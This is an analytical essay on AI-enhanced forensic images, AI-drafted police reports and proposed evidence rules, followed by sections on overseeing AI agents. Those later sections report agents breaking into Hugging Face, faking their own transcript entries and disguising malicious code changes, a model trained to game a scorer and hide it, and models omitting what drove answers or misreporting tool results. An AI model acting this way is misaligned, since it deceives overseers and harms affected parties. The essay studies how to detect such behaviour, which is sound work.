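Resch suggests how defence lawyers could attack such a video. Federal rules generally admit a duplicate as readily as an original, but define a duplicate as a copy that accurately reproduces the original. A lawyer can argue that a generative enhancement does not meet that definition and must meet the tests for expert evidence. Resch also advises the lawyer to make clear that the objection does not cover the raw footage, and to demand the settings, the activity logs and any other versions the analyst made.

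The demand to see other versions of the image may be the most valuable. If a posterior sampler renders a smudge as an 8 in 30% of runs, someone who wants an 8 has a 97% chance of getting at least one in ten runs. A jury shown only that picture cannot know that the program produced nine others.

Resch also uses the theorem by Cohen and colleagues that perfect realism at least doubles a program's uncertainty in his sample cross-examination. He takes it to mean that more realistic models necessarily become more uncertain about the scene, but the doubling applies only to posterior samplers. The theorem also does not show that any detail in the jury's picture is false, as a well-prepared opposing expert could point out. It would be better to ask the witness what else would fit the same pixels.

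### Invented features in pictures of real people

After a shooting, people share AI-enhanced pictures that no judge has screened. On 7 January 2026 a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renée Good in Minneapolis. NPR reported that people used AI to "unmask" the agent from video stills and spread the resulting face online with the name Steve Grove. The publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, who is named Steve Grove, had nothing to do with the shooting. The mask hid the lower half of the agent's face, so the software had to invent that half. Cooper and Farid's tests on masked photographs of senators show how much such invented faces vary from one attempt to the next.

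Later that month, federal agents in the same city shot and killed Alex Pretti. A sharp, AI-enhanced still from a bystander's blurry video of the scene spread widely. Documentary Magazine reports that the image had distorted limbs and led some people to believe that Pretti was holding a gun. He was holding a phone. At that distance, a phone and a gun differ by a few pixels, but which one people see strongly affects how they judge the shooting.

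Most viewers could have noticed the distorted limbs if they had looked for warning signs. The object in the hand was more dangerous because it could pass for a real one. A better program would remove the obvious faults first, which would make the picture more convincing but no more informative about the hand.

Enhanced pictures of suspects can also hinder identification. After the FBI released blurry photographs of a man suspected of killing the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, people posted AI-sharpened versions. The Verge described one with a different shirt and an exaggerated chin. Someone who knew the man might not have recognised him from that picture, and it might have resembled a stranger.

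Police have also edited photographs before giving them to face-recognition programs, using methods much older than generative AI. A 2019 investigation by Clare Garvie at Georgetown Law found that New York detectives replaced open mouths with closed lips from other people's pictures and copied one side of a face to fill in the other. In one case, they thought a suspect in a blurry image looked like the actor Woody Harrelson. They searched with a photograph of Harrelson and picked a man from the results, and officers later arrested him.

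The lips in the edited picture came from someone else, so a match that depends on them is evidence about that other person. An arrest made in this way does not show that the picture contained information about the suspect's face. If investigators tell a witness or a court that face recognition identified the suspect, without mentioning the edits, they present a guess as an independent finding.

### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

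Police forces have begun to use generative programs for written evidence too. The best-known tool is Draft One, which the body-camera maker Axon launched in April 2024. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and passes the transcript to a language model, originally a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The model writes a narrative in seconds, leaving bracketed gaps. The officer then fills in the gaps, edits the draft and signs it.

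At launch, the tool worked from sound alone. If an officer saw a man drop a bag but said nothing about it, the transcript left it out. The draft could also be wrong about what the microphone did pick up. One such error, in Heber City, Utah, was harmless because nobody could believe it. Police there told Fox 13 News that drafting software they were testing had produced a report in which an officer turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background.

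A believable mistake caused more concern. In September 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, where the court had decided *Puloka* six months earlier, told police it would not accept AI-assisted narratives for the time being. It cited an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene.

The evidence conflicts on whether the tools save time. Axon publicised an 82% reduction in report-writing time at the police department in Fort Collins, Colorado. But Ian Adams and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, with 85 officers and 755 reports, and found no significant effect on how long the reports took. The trial is the stronger evidence because randomisation prevented enthusiasm for the tool from determining which reports had AI help. Language models have improved since that 2024 study, but an officer who checks a draft properly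 still has to compare it with the recording or with memory.

There is less evidence on accuracy. Axon said a blinded comparison found its drafts at least as good as officers' own reports for completeness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence. None of these criteria measures whether a report matches what happened, so a report that names an officer who was not there could still score well on all five.

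Even an accurate AI draft can make a police report weaker evidence. An officer who writes from memory supplies a second observation of the event, with errors unrelated to those of the microphone. If the report and the recording agree, each supports the other. A draft made from the recording will usually agree with it whether or not the officer remembers anything, so that agreement corroborates nothing. For example, a police sergeant in Oklahoma City praised his AI draft to the Associated Press in 2024 for including the colour of a car, a detail that another officer had mentioned but he did not remember hearing.

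If the other officer had misheard a colour over the radio, the sergeant's signed report would appear to confirm the wrong colour, and by the trial the sergeant might sincerely remember it that way.

A defence lawyer needs the first draft of a police report to find out which words came from the software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found in 2025 that Axon's Draft One did not keep it. An Axon product manager had said the company designed it that way to spare customers extra disclosure problems. If a report turns out to be wrong, the officer can blame the software, and nobody can check that claim without the draft.

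Utah and California passed laws in 2025 on police reports written with AI. Utah's SB 180 requires a report written partly or wholly with generative AI to carry a notice, and its author to certify that they have checked it. California's SB 524 also requires disclosure, and it requires police to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report and to record who used the software and which footage it used. The California law is far more useful to anyone disputing a sentence in a report, because they can use the draft to see which words came from the AI, rather than just learning from a notice that some did.

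### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires an expert who relies on an AI program to show that the program is reliable. The rule does not clearly cover a non-expert who runs a program and presents its output in court. In an article abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin observes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit.

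The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The version it published in August 2025 applied the standards of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert, if a human giving the same evidence would have to qualify as an expert. It exempted simple scientific instruments.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows, Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* supported the proposed rule as a way to stop parties from using AI to bypass the safeguards for human experts. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said this was already happening, especially in criminal cases.

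Opponents had different objections. The National Law Review reports that the Justice Department cast the only vote against the draft in 2025, arguing that Rule 702 already covered such evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) shared the rule's aims but thought its text would encourage unreliable evidence. For example, by setting out how to admit a machine's output without an expert, the rule could make doing so look normal. Proskauer's *Machine-generated evidence challenges the federal rules* notes that the American Association for Justice, a bar association, called the rule too broad.

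In May 2026 the committee rewrote it. The new text, which Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out in full, replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence". A party that offers an AI product without an expert must establish that the evidence

1. will help the judge or jury,
2. has sufficient facts or data behind it,
3. comes from reliable principles and methods, and
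4. reflects a reliable application of them to the facts of the case.

The party would also have to give the other side notice, and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, which the draft note to the rule says could include convincing validation tests and studies showing a low error rate. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually exclude the result, though an expert may overcome this by showing a low error rate.

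The committee did not ask to publish the new version. On 3 and 4 June 2026 its parent body, the Standing Committee, took no action on the rule and sent it back for more study. Technology experts and lawyers were to discuss it at a symposium that October. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project. The committee has agreed that the revised text would need a new round of public comment, so the rule cannot take effect soon even if officials revive it.

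The committee is also holding another draft, Rule 901(c), in reserve for deepfakes. It would require someone who alleges a fake to produce evidence of fabrication before the other side has to prove that the item is more likely than not authentic. The committee sees little urgency because only 15 judges in a survey reported having dealt with the issue. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) gives the total surveyed as 931. A party that openly presents an enhanced video makes no false claim about its origin, so an authenticity test would often miss fabricated detail in it.

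Rule 707 would fit such a video better, but not perfectly. A party could argue that the video is a photograph and involves no expert opinion. The *Puloka* court applied its rule on expert testimony, and the same reasoning carries over, since drawing a gun where the camera recorded a grey patch amounts to giving an opinion about the patch. AI-drafted police reports would mostly fall outside the rule, because prosecutors use them to decide on charges and negotiate guilty pleas long before any trial.

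Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, to statements by AI. This would not exclude all AI statements, because the rule has many exceptions. The committee considers the rule a poor fit because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin could reply that this is a good reason to keep the statement out. His approach suits a ChatGPT answer that names a culprit better than it suits a picture, which a court may not regard as a statement.

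### Ontario, and England and Wales

Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported on 3 November that Ontario's draft rules for civil cases cover both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text due that month. Covering both together could help with partly generated material if the rules require parties to disclose enhancement as well as outright invention.

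Courts in England and Wales have long presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. In January 2025, after the Post Office had prosecuted hundreds of innocent branch managers using evidence from faulty accounting software, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing this presumption. The presumption concerns malfunction, but a generative program can mislead a court even when it works exactly as its makers intended, for example by turning a smudge into a crisp 8.

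The Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for England and Wales is closer to the theory, because an expert giving an evaluative opinion must consider what else could have produced the same smudge.

### Average reliability and the disputed detail

A court that applies general acceptance or validation asks whether experts trust the program, or how often it was right in tests. Both concern the method as a whole, but the parties are usually arguing about one detail because it is unclear.

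This selection can make a validated error rate very misleading. Suppose a program restores number plates, and 2% of the characters in its validation test are badly smudged. It gets 40% of those wrong and 0.2% of the rest. Its overall error rate is about 1%, which most courts would call low. But lawyers have no reason to dispute a character that everyone can read in the original, so the error rate among the characters they do dispute may be close to 40%.

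Another weakness of *Frye* is that acceptance of a method can change while the evidence stays the same. If forensic analysts tested a generative program thoroughly and came to trust it, the main reason for the *Puloka* ruling would disappear, but the ten seconds of video would still contain no more information about the shooting. A court might also exclude the output of a program that could help a jury by making faint but real information visible, merely because analysts had not yet studied the program.

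Under Rule 403, the judge weighed what a picture adds against how far it may mislead. That reasoning does not depend on what the profession accepts, and a judge could apply it to one object in one frame. Two parts of the Rule 707 draft could also be applied this narrowly. The fourth requirement concerns the facts of the case, and the note recommends asking whether anyone has validated the process in sufficiently similar circumstances. A court could take "similar" to mean similar lighting, distance and camera, or it could require the same degree of doubt about the same kind of detail, and only the second reading addresses the danger of fabricated detail.

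An analyst could run such a test. If the dispute is whether a man held a phone or a gun, the analyst could film both objects many times, using the same camera model, distance and lighting as the original footage, then enhance every clip. Suppose the program shows a gun in 60 of 100 clips of guns and in 45 of 100 clips of phones. The likelihood ratio is then 60 divided by 45, or about 1.3, so the gun in the enhanced picture is almost worthless as evidence, however sharp it looks. The analyst would also have to measure how well people can tell the objects apart in the unenhanced clips, since a jury could look at the original footage instead.

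If the police have kept the recording and the first draft, lawyers can check a disputed sentence in a police report without an experiment. They can play the audio to hear whether anyone said the words, and ask the officer about anything the microphone could not have picked up.

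## AI-written accounts used to oversee AI systems

People who supervise AI agents usually have far too many records to check in full, whereas a lawyer who doubts a sentence in a police report can play the recording behind it. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a long task by itself. Its transcript contains the commands it ran, the results and the reasoning it wrote along the way. In the summer of 2026, three investigators had six days to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Even if each transcript were only one million tokens long, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

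A model's internal activity is even harder to read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a model converts words into long lists of numbers, called activations, before producing words again, and that people cannot easily decode those numbers.

Overseers therefore rely on accounts written by AI. A summary of an agent's log is the easiest to check, because an overseer can compare it with the log. When a program translates activations into text, the activations still exist, but no person can read them to check the translation. When a model explains its own reasoning, an overseer may have nothing to compare the explanation with.

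### Summaries of agents' logs

The 1,300 transcripts came from an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

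The team gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents used about $400,000 of computing credit and wrote well over a thousand pages, so the investigators could not check all of the summaries either.

Some of the errors they caught were familiar kinds. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

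In a subtler error, the analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that another agent had been deceptive. That agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code at Hugging Face, with an innocent-looking description. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

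GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. A second copy of the same model is a poor check on the first because both are likely to make the same mistakes.

METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available.

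### Finding events and ruling them out

Because the logs survive, an investigator can open a transcript and confirm any event that a summary describes, but confirming that something did not happen is much harder. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an AI review of the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote during tests. The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. A person can verify each case of cheating by reading it, but the reliability of the second conclusion depends on how well the AI reviewer can notice underperformance.

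The Hugging Face investigation had the same difficulty. Some agents had learned to fake entries in their own transcripts, and an AI search found clear evidence of this in 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The investigators knew the search had missed several cases, including one by the agent that started the message board, so the true share was probably higher.

Reading a random sample of the about 1,200 transcripts that the search did not flag would show roughly how many it missed. If someone read 100 of them and found no faked entries, up to 3% of the group, or about 35 transcripts, could still contain some (at 95% confidence). Sampling takes far less time than reading everything, but it cannot rule out a rare event, and the overseer may be looking for a single one.

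The investigators did randomly sample 100 messages from the board to find out how complete their data were. They searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each message, and estimated from the results that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board.

Counts also depend on how the overseer words the question. One AI search found that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches found around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of tampering with the scoring.

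Tracing a claim back to the log is not always enough, because the log is only an observation of what the agent did and can be false or incomplete. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the result is "SPOOFTEST" because the agent had secretly substituted another command. All the faked entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests like this one. Most of the transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, often because a reset of its computing environment had wiped it.

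Outsiders have less to check against than the investigators did. OpenAI limited the published report to 30 passages of the agents' original reasoning, so the report paraphrases some of the others. Only people with access to the logs can tell whether those paraphrases are fair. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give independent evaluators data comparable to what the company's own risk assessors have, which would let more people make such checks.

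### Translating activations into text

Each layer of a language model produces a new list of numbers for every token. To translate one of these lists, researchers copy it from the model they are studying (the target) into a second language model (the translator), where the numbers for a word would normally go. They then ask the translator a question about the list.

Suppose the target has just read "United States", and the translator, asked which currency the country uses, answers "dollar". The target's activations may have contained the idea of a dollar, or they may have contained only the country's name, with the translator supplying the currency from its own memory. The answer is the same in both cases, but only the first would reveal something about the target beyond what it had read.

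*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two translation methods on questions of this kind. Patchscopes uses an ordinary language model as the translator, while LIT first trains the translator on activations paired with questions and answers. For comparison, the study gave the same questions to a model that saw the target's input text but none of its activations.

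With Llama 3.1, LIT answered 64% of the questions correctly on average and Patchscopes 38%. A model that saw only the text also got 64%. With a Ministral model, the text-only model got 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. Earlier research had used these tests as evidence that the methods work, but a program can pass them without any access to the target's internal activity.

Li and colleagues then wrote biographies of invented people and trained the target on them, so that it learned facts that could not have been in the translator's training data. In one version, each person's details suited the name, so someone with an Italian-sounding name might come from Italy. In another, they shuffled the details among the people, and in a third they made up the names and details entirely. The table gives the share of correct answers about each person's country.

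| Invented people | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details that suit the name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled details | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Made-up names and details | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second row suggests that LIT was guessing from the names, much as a program that always prints "3" relies on "3" being the more common digit. Someone who saw only the first row would probably conclude that LIT had read the target's knowledge.

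The reverse test is more damaging. When the researchers trained the translator, but not the target, on the made-up facts, the two methods still gave the made-up answers 12 to 50% of the time, depending on the method and the question. A faithful translation would have contained none of these facts, because the target had not been trained on them.

The zeros in the last row may instead have occurred because the target's activations contained little about these facts in a form that any method could easily read. In a related test with at most ten possible answers to each question, a simple classifier trained directly on the target's activations got only 18 to 38% right. All the models were also small, with about 8 billion parameters.

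A translator from an unrelated model family would make it easier to tell which model the knowledge in an answer came from. But when a Ministral model translated Llama's activations, LIT's accuracy fell to 20% or less on every kind of question.

### Rebuilding the activations from the description

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a check into the training itself. Their translator turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and has to produce the original numbers. Training rewards the translator for descriptions from which the reconstructor can do this well. The score is the fraction of variance explained,

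$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $h$ is the real activation, $\hat{h}$ is the one rebuilt from the description, and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. The translators for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A score that high is good evidence that the descriptions depend on the particular activation, because fluent text unrelated to it would score no better than the average. To check whether the two models had developed a private code, the researchers also reworded the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French, and the score fell only slightly.

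But a description can pass this check just by describing the target's input text, since that text largely determines the activation. The descriptions sometimes quote the text word for word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model given the full text would probably do well on all five tests they use to track the translators' progress. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in earlier tests.

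False details also pass the check. When the target read about Korean historical records, the translator named a specific source that the text did not mention. False claims about the text were common and did not become rarer as training went on and the score improved. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the rebuilt activation more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too unreliable to identify which claims were false. A false claim on the right subject also helped the reconstruction more than an irrelevant one, probably because even the wrong Korean source points the reconstructor towards Korean history.

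The researchers therefore read the descriptions for broad themes, which are right more often than details, and give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens. They could test these methods only on claims about the text, because nobody has a record of what the model was planning to check other claims against.

The score is also an average, like PSNR for images. Between 20 and 40% of the variation remains unexplained, and a brief plan to deceive someone might account for very little of the total.

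### Leads from the descriptions

The best evidence for these translations comes from cases where researchers confirmed them independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model wrote anything in it. This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data, which they confirmed by finding examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

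Another test is to edit a description and observe what the model does next. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet about a carrot, the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed as they intended only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. The description had evidently captured something that affected the rhyme, but not the whole plan.

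In a third test, AI auditors investigated a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in an automatic scoring program and to hide that it was doing so. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes. It had learned about the flaws from fake documents, including one about an invented Oxford study. With the translator's help, auditors could find the cause of the behavior without seeing any training data.

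However, the translator started as a copy of the altered model, so its parameters also contained what the fake documents taught. It may have drawn on that knowledge, as the translators did in the tests by Li and colleagues. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, because the copy learned the same things. It matters more to someone who wants to know whether the model was using that knowledge when it put chocolate in a particular recipe.

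The amount of text the method generates limits how widely overseers can use it. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens. Describing a million-token agent log in full would produce about half a billion tokens of text, which another AI would have to summarise.

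Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that turn activations into text. But according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Models' explanations of their own reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and any chat model will explain an answer if asked. An explanation given afterwards is weaker evidence than reasoning written beforehand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model questioned later can draw new conclusions from the whole conversation, so its reply may include something that played no part in the original answer.

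Researchers can test whether an explanation includes what drove an answer by changing one part of the prompt, seeing whether the answer changes, and looking for that part in the explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added to its instructions a line of code that rewarded even numbers, it nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The effect was fragile and did not appear in the publicly available version of the model, so the experiment shows that a model can leave out what drove its answer, but not how often this happens.

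In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculating tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's different result, so its answer was arithmetically correct but false as an account of what the tool returned.

The researchers also measured how often Opus 4.6 wrote that it might be in a test, and compared this with descriptions of its activations at 50 random points in each response. They counted a response as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions treated the situation as a test. The rate was 4% on ordinary coding sessions and above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing.

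These figures are better for comparing evaluations than for estimating how often the model recognises a test. With 50 descriptions per response, a false alarm in one description per thousand would flag 5% of responses. The method can also miss clear cases. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, its written reasoning mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions did. If such a mention fills 1% of a response, 50 random points will miss it 61% of the time.

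The direction of the results is better supported. When the researchers rewrote the prompts to be more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Written reasoning can still reveal a lot. In the Hugging Face incident, agents wrote openly about faking their transcripts, and much of what investigators know about the agents' motives comes from such passages. But an admission is much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose a model mentions a hidden influence in 30% of cases where there is one and in 1% of cases where there is none. A mention then has a likelihood ratio of 30, and silence has a ratio of 0.71. If a hidden influence affects 20% of answers, a mention raises the probability that one is present to 88%, while silence lowers it only to 15%.

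What a model omits from its written reasoning may be becoming even less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Where the theorems apply

Iagaru and colleagues' argument about the feasible set applies to any account that must specify something its record leaves open. Suppose a reset wiped part of an agent's log, and the agent may have read a password file during the missing period. A summary that must state whether the agent read the file, instead of reporting the gap, will be false for one of the two possible histories.

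The same argument may explain some of the false details in translated activations. A single activation may be enough to identify the subject as Korean history but not the source. The translator could have left the source unnamed, but it had learned to write from examples that another Claude model produced under instructions to be "specific and precise". A translator trained to report only the theme would be better for an overseer who needs nothing more.

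The theorems about squared error apply exactly to the step that rebuilds the activation from its description. Training pushes the reconstructor towards the posterior mean of the activation, given the description. If an ideal reconstructor explains 70% of the variance, the remaining 30% is the lowest error that those descriptions allow. A reconstructor whose outputs had to be indistinguishable from real activations could keep its error to at most twice that, or 60% of the variance.

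The trade-off between realism and fidelity applies to the descriptions and summaries themselves only by analogy, because there is no agreed way to measure how far a paragraph is from a process inside a network, and no agreed collection of genuine descriptions that a realistic one would have to resemble. When a model explains its own reasoning, it is also unclear whether the explanation should represent every computation behind the answer or only the considerations that would have changed it. Experiments like the one with odd and even numbers test only whether the explanation represents those considerations.
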